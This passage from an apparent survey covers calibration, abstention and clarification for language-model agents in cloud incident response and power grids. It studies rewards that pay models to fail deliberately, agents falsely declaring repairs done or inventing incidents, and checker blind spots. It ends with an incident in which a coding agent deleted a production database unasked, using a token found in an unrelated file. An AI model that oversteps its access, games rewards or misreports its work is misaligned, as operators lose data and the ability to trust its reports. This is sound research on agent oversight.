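where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.02$, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.082, so the next sets are larger. Each success raises it by 0.002. *Green SARC* (2026) used this method to predict upper limits on what agents' workloads would cost. After a change from short conversations to long ones, a fixed cutoff covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90% and would have rejected work needlessly. The adaptive version returned to 90.0%.

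The method passed this test under shift, but the cost of a workload is known as soon as it finishes, whereas the true cause of an incident may take days to establish. The method also becomes more careful only after it has missed, and in the shop the first miss could be the deletion. None of these variants was tested on whether a language-model agent's diagnosis or action was right.

### A reward for honest confidence

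A developer can instead change what training rewards. The idea is to use a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score. The Brier score is one example. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and rewarded it with

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer is right with probability $p$. The expected penalty is

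$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Subtracting this from the expected value of $Y$, which is $p$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the model's average reward is highest when its reported confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. The average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns 0.27.

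Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to notice missing evidence. They then tested the model on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge.

| Method | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
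|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model judging answers | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, the calibration reward nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the reduction in error came from the reward. The model trained for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when the researchers only prompted it to reason about its uncertainty.

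The error was seven times as large on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, but still less than half the error after ordinary training. The ranking remained almost as accurate. An operator could therefore rely on such a model to identify which of two unfamiliar repairs is riskier, but not to determine whether either one clears a threshold of 0.9.

Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 outside it. A variant first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had an ECE of 0.18 outside mathematics, but answered only 44% of the unfamiliar questions correctly, compared with 51% without the examples.

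Ma and colleagues dispute that calibration can be improved with almost no loss of accuracy. In their experiments on competition mathematics, adding a calibration term to the reward reduced accuracy noticeably. They prove that, while a model is overconfident, the adjustments that would improve its accuracy partly conflict with those that would improve its calibration. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes only the best possible end point of training, not how a model gets there.

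Their remedy is to reward the text of the answer for correctness and, separately, the tokens of the confidence report for calibration. They also compare the confidence partly with the success rate of a group of attempts at the same problem. If three of eight attempts are right, a target of 0.375 is more informative than a 1 or a 0 for each attempt. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of training for correctness alone. The training problems were also mathematical, so this is evidence about familiar tasks.

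### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A reward that balances correctness and calibration badly can train a model to give wrong answers deliberately. In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues compared a range of reward functions on small models in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and incurs no Brier penalty. Whether the reward function favours such answers depends on how much weight it gives to correctness.

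The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt at a question that the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly. A deliberately wrong answer receives a reward of 0. The last two columns give the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on easy and hard HotpotQA questions after training with each reward.

| Reward | Honest attempt at $p = 0.2$ | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.20 | 63% | 21% |
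| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.04 | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 53% | 10% |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.16 | 0% | 0% |

When the penalty is doubled, failing on purpose gives a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below one half. The model's accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, where the chance of success is usually that low. Some of its answers were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. An operator might welcome that reply, but the training also taught the model to give up on questions it could sometimes have answered.

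Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse, without making it worthwhile for a model to fail deliberately. The models mostly leaned towards underconfidence or overconfidence as intended. For an agent that can delete data, a reward that favours underconfidence seems the better choice. It is unknown whether the effect would persist on unfamiliar work, because in this comparison they tested each model on held-out questions from the dataset it had trained on.

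### Tools that raise confidence and tools that lower it

These rewards were developed for models that answer from memory or from supplied text. Agents also receive results from tools, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that two kinds of tool affect confidence in opposite directions: evidence tools, such as web search, which return information, and verification tools, such as a program that runs code, which can show that something has failed.

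The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence on questions it got wrong without tools, with a prompt to use tools, and after reinforcement learning with tools.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
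| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Xuan and colleagues think this happens because a search nearly always returns something, and the model mistakes finding information for finding the answer. Code that doesn't work, by contrast, produces an error message. Reading the shop's logs would be closer to search, since they contain plenty of text whether or not they reveal the cause. A query that compares the newest order in each copy is closer to verification, because it can contradict the plan.

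The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the tools from those of the tasks, because search was used for factual questions and code for mathematics. When the researchers only prompted the model to use code, its accuracy on MATH-500 also fell from 63% to 49%, so some of the lost confidence may reflect trouble with the tool. Even with verification tools, average confidence on wrong answers was 0.87 or more, which is far too high.

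Training with a calibration reward reduced the problem, but with Damani and colleagues' reward, the smallest search agent's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43% to 22%. This may be because, under the reward's formula, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns only 0.04 more than giving up, which gives a weak model little incentive to try. Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward that always gives a right answer at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, which raises the incentive to at least 0.20.

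| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | ECE on unfamiliar questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.70 → 0.29 | 0.61 → 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.41 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.11 |

This is the best evidence here that a gain in calibration can carry over to new material, though the change in material was modest. The unfamiliar questions, from a checked version of SimpleQA, were also short and factual, and the agents searched the same copy of Wikipedia. Calibration also improved when live web search replaced that copy. The researchers trained a separate agent for mathematics with code, and its ECE on the AIME problems stayed above 0.5. They didn't test whether a search agent's calibration carries over to running commands.

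### Choosing which question to ask

A well-calibrated agent still has to decide when to ask for help. *Value of Information* (2026) takes the theory section's reasoning about when to intervene and applies it to individual questions. The agent asks only if the expected gain from the answer outweighs the burden of asking. In the shop, asking whether the second copy is complete could save the orders, while asking what to name the new volume could make little difference.

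Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply a version of this to the details of a tool call. Their agent lists the calls that would fit the user's request and gives each a probability $\pi(c)$. If the engineer writes "restart the database" and there are two copies, each possible call has a probability of one half. The value of a question $q$ with possible replies $r$ is

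$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_r\Bigl[\max_c \pi(c \mid r)\Bigr] - \max_c \pi(c).$$

Asking "which copy?" raises the highest probability from 0.5 to 1, so the question's value is 0.5. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking about the same detail again, and acts when no remaining question has a high enough value.

The researchers tested this on requests about documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files, with a language model simulating the user. The table gives results with GPT-4o. "Correct calls" is the proportion of tool calls with all the right details.

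| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions, ambiguous requests | Correct calls, complete requests | Questions, complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a tool for asking | 43% | 2.68 | 61% | 2.15 |
| Best competing prompt | 56% | 2.56 | 68% | 2.10 |
| Suri and colleagues' agent | 60% | 1.39 | 72% | 1.08 |

The new agent asked roughly half as many questions and got more calls right. But it still asked roughly one question per task when the request already contained everything it needed. The scheme doesn't penalise the first question about any detail, which may partly explain this.

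In Suri and colleagues' study, 40% of calls on ambiguous requests were wrong, compared with 28% on complete ones. The study doesn't count missed questions directly, but the 12-point gap is a rough sign of how much ambiguity the agent's questions failed to clear up.

They also used these probabilities as a training reward. The trained models had to choose between asking, calling a tool, declining and answering directly. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 36.5% to 65.2% correct choices, compared with 55.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. These results are the best of three training runs, and the test came from the same benchmark as the training data. There is stronger evidence that the prompting method generalises, because it needs no training and worked with a second model and in all five domains, though none of these was cloud operations.

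A more serious limit for the shop is that the method treats any detail the request already specifies as certain. The plan to delete the crashing copy's volume is fully specified, so the agent would see nothing to ask about, even though it doesn't know whether the other copy is complete. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* partly addresses this by prompting for separate figures for confidence in the action and uncertainty about the request.

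### Paying a model to abstain

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether a prompt alone could make models decline to answer questions they would get wrong. The prompt includes a request for the model's confidence, a payoff scheme of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The payoffs appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

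After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess, so they could measure both how often it withheld a right answer and how often it gave a wrong one. The table covers PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts.

| Model | Method | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to say "I don't know" | 53% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | Cutoff on stated confidence | 18% | 34% |
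| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 19% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission to say "I don't know" | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cutoff on stated confidence | 15% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 12% | 50% |

Permission to decline questions had very different effects on different models. With that permission, a small Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM was more consistent, but for GPT-5 mini it did slightly worse than a plain cutoff on stated confidence. With either method, GPT-5 mini still gave about a third of its wrong answers.

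The models also didn't follow the payoffs closely. A model would maximise its score by answering only when its chance of being right was above 70%. GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64.5% of the time, for an average score of 0.29 per answer, so it would have scored more by declining every question.

Raising the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. In a version of the prompt without the principles, 41.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong with the small penalty and 42.5% with the large one, even though the large penalty justifies answering only when confidence is above 99.4%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the share of wrong answers to 28.5%. An operator who tells the shop's agent that a wrong deletion costs 50,000 dollars shouldn't assume that the agent will apply the corresponding confidence threshold, so a separate program should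 enforce it.

The improvement did carry over to other factual questions. Zong and colleagues tested five models on three datasets. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the full prompt separated right answers from wrong ones better than simpler versions did. All three datasets contain short questions with one correct answer, and none of the models had a tool to call or an action to withhold.

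## Tests on cloud incidents and power networks

Researchers began testing confidence on real cloud incidents in 2023, with a system that scored root causes proposed by language models. Most later tests on cloud systems measure whether an agent finds or repairs the fault, but not how confident it is. A 2021 power-network competition scored agents partly on warning the operator, but those agents were not language models.

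### Past incidents as a check on confidence

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, wanted to tell on-call engineers how far to trust a proposed root cause. The team, mostly from Microsoft, had good reason to. GPT-4 named the right cause in 43% of incidents, and older models did so in 22% to 31%. A separate use of GPT-4 then estimated the confidence:

1. A search program finds the past incidents whose descriptions most resemble the new one, about 15 on average, with the causes that engineers recorded.
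2. GPT-4 reads these and the new incident, writes several short analyses, and answers yes or no to whether it has enough evidence to judge the cause. The share of yes answers is the first score.
3. GPT-4 then sees the proposed cause and rates its accuracy, its support in the past incidents and its usefulness to an engineer. The average rating is the second score.
4. A fitted function turns the two scores into a confidence. The researchers chose the function that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on 2,000 incidents, and tested it on 3,000 others.

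The table gives the ECE for each model that proposed causes.

| Proposing model | Both scores, fitted | Second score only, fitted | Both scores, not fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.082 | 0.157 | 0.118 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three past incidents | 0.084 | 0.192 | 0.121 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, more past incidents | 0.053 | 0.156 | 0.112 |
| Text-DaVinci-003, three past incidents | 0.081 | 0.219 | 0.132 |
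| Text-DaVinci-003, more past incidents | 0.072 | 0.189 | 0.176 |

The first score cut the error by about half or more. GPT-4 gives this score before receiving the proposed cause, so it reflects only how well past incidents cover the new one and works as a kind of novelty check. When the score was low, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right causes too low, which is a good reason to discount its rating in those cases.

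However, the check could miss a new fault described in familiar words, because the search compares descriptions and would still find plenty of similar incidents. For example, GPT-4 could reasonably judge a dozen past database crashes to be ample evidence, even if the second copy of the database was complete in all of them and is out of date in the current one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the method on kinds of fault withheld from the collection.

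The researchers report no AUROC, and giving every GPT-4 diagnosis a confidence of 0.434 would also have produced an ECE near zero. Their human evaluation gives a better idea of discrimination. People compared GPT-4's causes with the recorded ones for diagnoses with confidence above 0.8, and judged 86% of them clearly or very similar. That is about twice GPT-4's overall success rate, so the method probably discriminates, but the comparison is rough because GPT-4, not people, labelled the causes used for the overall rate. About one in seven of the high-confidence diagnoses was still not clearly similar to the recorded cause, which is too many for the shop even with a fresh snapshot.

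### A label computed from the investigation

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and diagnoses Kubernetes incidents with read-only tools. A prototype included the model's own confidence, but this confidence was uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same incident, so the researchers replaced it with a label computed by a fixed rule.

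The rule uses the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of background sources that matched the alarm. The three possible sources are written repair procedures, similar past incidents, and notes on the affected subsystem.

| Tool calls that succeeded | No source | One source | Two or three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or no calls made | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Some, but under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
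| 60% or more, but not all | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

The rule measures whether the agent's queries got answers and doesn't consider the diagnosis itself, so the label would be the same if the agent blamed the network instead of a corrupt volume after the same investigation. The rule also doesn't account for queries the agent never made. In the shop example, the agent reads the logs and metrics successfully, and a crashing database would easily match a repair procedure and a past incident. The diagnosis would therefore be labelled "Very High" even though the agent never checked how recent the second copy's orders were.

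ARGUS also has a gate that rejects reports with too little evidence. For a program that keeps crashing, the gate requires the program's state and its logs, both of which the shop's agent would have.

The researchers injected ten faults into a test cluster and ran the agent once on each. They report that it named the correct root cause every time, although their reviewers scored two of the ten diagnoses as only partly correct. Applying the rule to the published tool-call counts gives "Very High" to seven diagnoses, including both of the partly correct ones, and "High" to the other three, which were all fully correct. The label therefore has an AUROC of 0.31 for separating fully correct diagnoses from partly correct ones. Two partly correct diagnoses are far too few to show that the label does worse than chance, but failed calls don't necessarily mean a bad diagnosis. When the agent lacked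 permission to inspect a failed machine, for example, it found the cause through events and metrics instead. On-call engineers who saw the label disagreed about whether it helped.

A better measure of evidence would check whether the agent made the observations that establish the cause. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built such a measure in *Cloud-OpsBench*. They injected 754 faults of 57 types into two demonstration systems, an online shop called OnlineBoutique and a ticket service called TrainTicket. They recorded what each diagnostic tool returned, so that every agent could investigate exactly the same incident. For each fault, they also listed the facts an investigator must establish. If a service sends its traffic nowhere, for instance, the agent must see that the service has no working destinations, which labels it uses to find them, and that the running programs lack one of those labels.

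For two of the 11 models they tested, their figures are detailed enough to work out how often a diagnosis was right with and without complete evidence:

| Model and system | Right when evidence was complete | Right when evidence was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 54% | 6% |

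If complete evidence were used as a confidence score, its AUROC would be 0.70 to 0.80 in these four cases. That compares well with most of the methods in earlier sections and supports the idea behind the ARGUS label. But complete evidence is a better sign of a correct conclusion for some models than for others. Qwen3-14B often collected everything it needed and then drew the wrong conclusion, so a label based on evidence alone would badly overrate its conclusions.

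The annotators knew the true cause when they wrote down which facts mattered. During a live incident nobody knows the cause, so an operator can only require the evidence that similar alarms have needed before. The AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 is therefore probably closer to an upper limit for this kind of label than to what an operator should expect.

### Stopping at the first plausible cause

GPT-5 was right on 68% of the cases in each system, but 43% to 49% of its right diagnoses rested on incomplete evidence. Wang and colleagues examined 100 such diagnoses by three models. In 73% of them, the agent stopped as soon as it saw a telling error message, without tracing it back to the faulty setting or component. In another 22%, the evidence still fitted more than one cause. In the remaining 5%, the agent had established the cause in a valid way that the annotators had missed.

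Diagnosing a fault from its error message works as long as the message usually has the same cause. It fails when a new fault produces a familiar message. Of the four senses of "outside the training distribution", this is the least tested. Agents that rely on error messages will tend to score well on a benchmark with 754 cases and only 57 types of fault. An operator could see an agent's good record on such cases without realising that much of it depends on no new faults appearing.

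Averages over a benchmark can hide total failure on one kind of incident. On TrainTicket, GPT-5's accuracy was 88% on easy faults, 89% on medium ones and zero on hard ones, which were slowdowns in which every service could look healthy. The best model's accuracy on the hard faults was 29%. An agent with GPT-5's accuracy that reported a confidence of 0.68 on every case would have been almost perfectly calibrated overall, despite being wrong on every hard fault.

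Fixing on a cause too early also goes with wrong answers. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, had six open models diagnose faults in two systems, then used GPT-5 to look for 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 3,073 of the runs. Four kinds were the clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis:

- settling on one hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives
- repeating the same reasoning without making progress
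- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after later evidence contradicted it

The share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower when one of these was present. This is only a correlation, and hard incidents may well cause both the poor reasoning and the wrong answer. The pattern may also differ in stronger models, since the best model tested placed the right cause among its top three for only 36% of faults in one system and 9% in the other.

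Still, these signs appear in the agent's log, where a monitor could look for them before a repair goes ahead. Riddell and colleagues judged completed runs, so whether such a monitor would help is still untested. I would start with beliefs that the tool output contradicts, since an operator can check for those without knowing the true cause.

Adding examples from past cases to the prompt, a possible remedy for hasty diagnosis, had mixed effects. In Cloud-OpsBench, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.83 on OnlineBoutique but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.55 on TrainTicket.

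### Explaining an incident that never happened

An agent asked for a cause may report one even when nothing is wrong. In May 2026, Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026, *Causely*) asked each of four agents three questions about a healthy demonstration system with 24 services. They asked one question about the system's general health. In the other two, they said that an alarm for checkout errors had gone off, and asked which services it affected and what had caused it.

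Two of the agents reported a false incident on two of their three questions. Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, found refused connections in the checkout logs and traced them to another service's restart. That restart had happened 74 minutes earlier, and the problem was long over. HolmesGPT, running on Claude Sonnet, tried to test the connection to the checkout service. The test failed because the agent couldn't access the command-line tool it needed from its working directory, but HolmesGPT concluded that checkout wasn't responding and described damage across several services.

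Claude Code and a second version of HolmesGPT raised no false alarms, but they took a long time to assess the healthy system. Claude Code averaged 348 seconds per question about it and 92 seconds per question about a real fault. Dalal and colleagues suggest that raw logs and metrics never show outright that nothing is wrong, so the agent has no obvious point to stop looking.

They work for Causely, which sells a remedy, a continuously updated map of services and likely causes that agents can query. With the map, the agents raised one false alarm in 12 questions, compared with four without it. This is weak evidence for the product because there were so few questions and only one run of each. The false alarms are more useful because they show how an agent can construct a convincing but false explanation from real log lines. An operator could easily run the same test by asking an agent to explain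 an alarm that never went off.

The experiment didn't measure the agents' stated confidence, so it's unclear whether they were less sure of the invented incidents than of the real one.

### Repairs declared complete

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of repairs. In autumn 2026, the researchers ran ten models on 20 tasks in live Kubernetes systems, for 3,000 trials in total. The agent had an hour to repair the system and declare that it was finished. A program then monitored the system under traffic for three minutes. It also restarted the affected service or set off the fault's trigger again, and checked that the agent had left protected data intact and made only permitted changes.

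GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%, averaged over all their reasoning settings. The other seven models passed between 26% and 39%. The best single setting was one of GPT-6 Astra's. The researchers report three different pass rates for it, 60%, 64.3% and 65%.

The agents declared about 2,675 repairs finished, but only about 40% of those passed, compared with 66% to 84% of the submissions by Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents. Part of the difference may come from the repair checks, which an agent could fail for changing a setting outside the permitted list even if it was right that the service had recovered.

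Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault, and in 595 trials on these tasks the agent carried out only part of the reference repair. Only 15 of those trials passed, but the agents declared 549 of them finished. A declaration of success was therefore almost no evidence that the agent had found every fault.

Even agents that found the whole repair often failed. In 1,638 trials, the agent took every action in the reference solution, and 59% of these trials passed. The failures were of two main types:

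- In 340 trials, the agent stopped before the system had recovered. Sometimes a backlog was still draining. More often the original fault had left damage behind, such as duplicated records, which the agent hadn't cleaned up.
- In 329 trials, the agent broke a safety rule, often by undoing its own success. For example, some agents raised a limit on database connections to a good value and later raised it too far.

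So these agents needed to get better at judging when they were done, so that they stopped neither too early nor too late. Longer reasoning didn't help much. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost more than doubled.

A small side experiment by Fu and colleagues comes close to testing whether an agent can recognise a fault that behaves strangely. They changed a task so that a hidden process brought the fault back about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. They ran one model configuration 17 times and required it to state whether the fault was resolved. In 11 runs it wrongly reported success, each time after a test write to the database happened to succeed before the fault returned. In the other six runs, it correctly reported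 that the fault was still there. On the normal version of the task, it repaired the fault and reported this correctly in all 17 runs.

The agent had tested its repair before each of the 11 false reports, and the test had passed, so the reports weren't careless. It seems to have assumed that this fault, like most, would stay fixed. A second test write a minute later would probably have revealed the problem. The researchers designed the experiment to check their grading program, so it gives only tentative evidence about agents.

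A good diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair, either. In ARGUS, the agent correctly found that a program's image had a non-existent version tag, then recommended a command for Amazon's image registry, although the image came from a different one. Fu and colleagues cite the R2Act benchmark, in which 40% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action. Operators should therefore ask for separate confidence estimates for the diagnosis and the repair.

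### What these benchmarks reward

None of the three benchmarks from 2026 gives credit for accurate confidence or for a justified refusal to act. Their scoring mostly discourages both:

| Benchmark | What the agent must deliver | What happens if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-OpsBench | One component and one type of fault | A missing answer counts as wrong |
| Causely | A written answer to each question | The scoring rules have no category for "I don't know" |
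| Incident-Arena | A working repair | A trial with no changes fails |

On Incident-Arena, an agent that noticed something odd, left the system alone and called an engineer would get the same score as one that deleted the data. Kalai and colleagues' argument about exam scoring applies directly here. Riddell and colleagues required three hypotheses for each incident and noticed models adding weakly supported second and third ones to fill the list.

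Other operations benchmarks may measure confidence or abstention. Fu and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks on eight properties, but don't include either of these. Only one of the 13, ORCA-bench, fully includes cases where the right answer is that nothing is wrong. These cases make up 195 of its 1,079 tasks, and the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

None of the three compares familiar faults with faults withheld from the agent. Incident-Arena comes closest, because its researchers wrote new faults and blocked access to code-hosting sites. That stops an agent from looking up the answer, but it doesn't test whether the agent can tell that a fault is new. In Cloud-OpsBench, the agent receives a list of all permitted fault types, so it never meets a fault that isn't on the list.

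A small change to Cloud-OpsBench would fix this. Researchers could remove the true fault type from the list in a fifth of the cases, add the option "none of these", and ask for a confidence with every answer. The recorded incidents could stay as they are. The results would show how often agents notice that the true fault type is missing, and whether their confidence falls when it is.

### Warning a grid operator before a failure

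Operators of power networks have the same choice between acting and asking for help, usually with less time to make it. When an overloaded line switches off, its load moves to the remaining lines and may overload them too, so one fault can grow into a blackout within minutes.

RTE, which runs France's transmission network, has organised a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". Agents operate a simulated grid by switching connections at substations and adjusting generators. *Learning to run a power network with trust*, by Antoine Marot, Benjamin Donnot and colleagues, describes the 2021 edition, in which an agent also had to send the human operator an alarm when it had low confidence in its own actions, and name the part of the grid in trouble.

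Each alarm used part of an attention budget that recovered slowly, so an agent couldn't protect itself by sounding the alarm constantly. The score combined the cost of running the grid with the quality of the alarms. A good alarm came early enough for the operator to act and close enough to the failure to be relevant.

The budget discourages alarms, much as the price $a$ of asking an engineer discourages questions in the cost rule, except that the deterrent grows stronger as the budget runs down. An agent with plenty of budget can warn about a modest risk, but one with a single alarm left should save it unless the present danger is worse than any it expects before the budget recovers. This requires good discrimination and some idea of the risks likely later in the day.

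Grid2Op, the open-source simulator behind the competitions, later gained a second kind of warning, in which the agent flags individual lines whose loss it doubts it could handle. When a simulated attack then disconnects a line, the default reward depends on whether the agent had flagged that line and whether the grid survives the following period:

| | Grid survives | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had warned | −1 | +2 |
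| Agent had not warned | +1 | −10 |

If the probability of a blackout is $p$, warning earns $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average, and staying silent earns $(1-p)-10p=1-11p$. Warning is better when

$$3p-1 > 1-11p, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

An agent should therefore warn whenever its confidence in surviving is below about 0.86. The scoring rewards warnings that precede a failure and penalises needless ones, an incentive that the cloud benchmarks lack.

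However, it doesn't fully test calibration, because an agent that puts the risk at 1% and one that puts it at 14% both stay silent and get the same score. The threshold is also much lower than the shop's 0.999. Agents can practise on the simulator that later tests them, so a good score shows that they recognise dangers the simulator can produce. It is much weaker evidence that they would recognise a kind of failure the simulator's designers left out.

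### What language-model agents leave to solvers

Language-model agents for power networks mostly leave the physics calculations to conventional software. Jin, Kim and Kwon's *GridMind* (2025) lets an engineer ask questions in ordinary language. The model turns each question into calls to software that finds the cheapest safe way to run the generators, or checks whether the grid would survive the loss of any single component. *Grid-Agent* (2025) plans corrective actions for overloads and voltage problems. It uses a power-flow solver while planning, then tests the plan in a simulated copy of the network and can roll the changes back.

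This division of labour is sensible because a solver does arithmetic far more reliably than a language model. Since the arithmetic is rarely the source of error, a confidence report should cover whether the model misread the request, chose the wrong limits or left out a possible action, and whether the data describing the network is wrong. Reaching a solution doesn't rule out these errors, because the solution only has to fit the data the solver received.

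Both studies mainly report how well the agents complete their tasks. Neither presents calibration as a finding, so they leave open whether such an agent recognises when it has set up the wrong problem.

### Checkers that read the same telemetry

A natural safeguard is to have a second model, or a solver, check the agent's plan. Its value depends on where the checker gets its information. Telemetry is the stream of measurements and logs that a system sends out about itself. Let $y$ be the true state of the system, $x$ the telemetry, and $b$ the verdict of a checker that sees only $x$ and the agent's plan, which is itself based on $x$. Then

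$$\Pr(y \mid x, b) = \Pr(y \mid x).$$

The verdict adds nothing for someone who has already extracted all the information in the telemetry. Real agents misread telemetry, so a checker can still help catch those mistakes, but it cannot detect errors in $x$ itself.

Suppose the dashboard shows a stale second copy as complete in 1% of the shop's incidents. In the other 99%, the agent misreads the evidence 5% of the time, and a checker misses 10% of those mistakes.

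| Safeguard | Share of plans that are wrong and go ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| One checker reading the same dashboard | 1.5% |
| Five such checkers, making independent mistakes | 1.0% |
| One direct query that catches 99% of wrong plans | 0.06% |

The first checker is well worth having, but adding more can never bring the figure below 1%, and the shop can tolerate only 0.1%. Agreement between repeated runs is limited in the same way, except that here the shared mistake is in the data. Using a different company's model as the checker doesn't change the limit, because both models would read the same dashboard.

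The cloud tests include errors that a checker could miss if it relied on the same evidence as the agent. When HolmesGPT's connection test failed because a tool was missing, a checker that read only "checkout not responding" would have had good reason to agree. Running the test again from another machine would have exposed the mistake. In Incident-Arena's side experiment, a second model reading the log would have found a successful test write and approved the repair. The grading program caught the false reports because it observed the system directly, and for longer.

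Power networks have a partial defence, because they take more measurements than they strictly need. If the meters at the two ends of a short line disagree by 30 megawatts, at least one of them is wrong. Control rooms use this redundancy in a calculation called state estimation. In its simplest form, the measurements $z$ depend on the state of the grid $s$ through a known matrix $H$, with small random errors $e$:

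$$z = Hs + e.$$

The software finds the estimate $\hat{s}$ that fits best and raises an alarm if the leftover mismatch $z - H\hat{s}$ is large. Most single faulty meters show up this way. But suppose an error changes the measurements by $Hc$ for some $c$, so that the false readings are consistent with one another. The best estimate then moves to $\hat{s}+c$, and the mismatch is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{s}+c) = z - H\hat{s},$$

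exactly as before. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter pointed out in 2009 that an attacker could exploit this to falsify readings without setting off the alarm. An accident could have the same effect, if a shared fault happened to distort several meters consistently. A language-model agent, its checker and its power-flow solver would then all work from the same wrong picture of the grid, and their agreement would add no protection.

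A useful checker therefore needs to observe for itself whatever the plan depends on, such as the newest order in each copy of the shop's database. The operator should also make sure that the two readings come from different copies. If a connection silently sends both queries to the same copy, the newest orders will match even if the other copy is far behind.

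## Incidents and operating practice with deployed agents

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes these steps:

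1. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but every Railway token could perform any operation in any environment.
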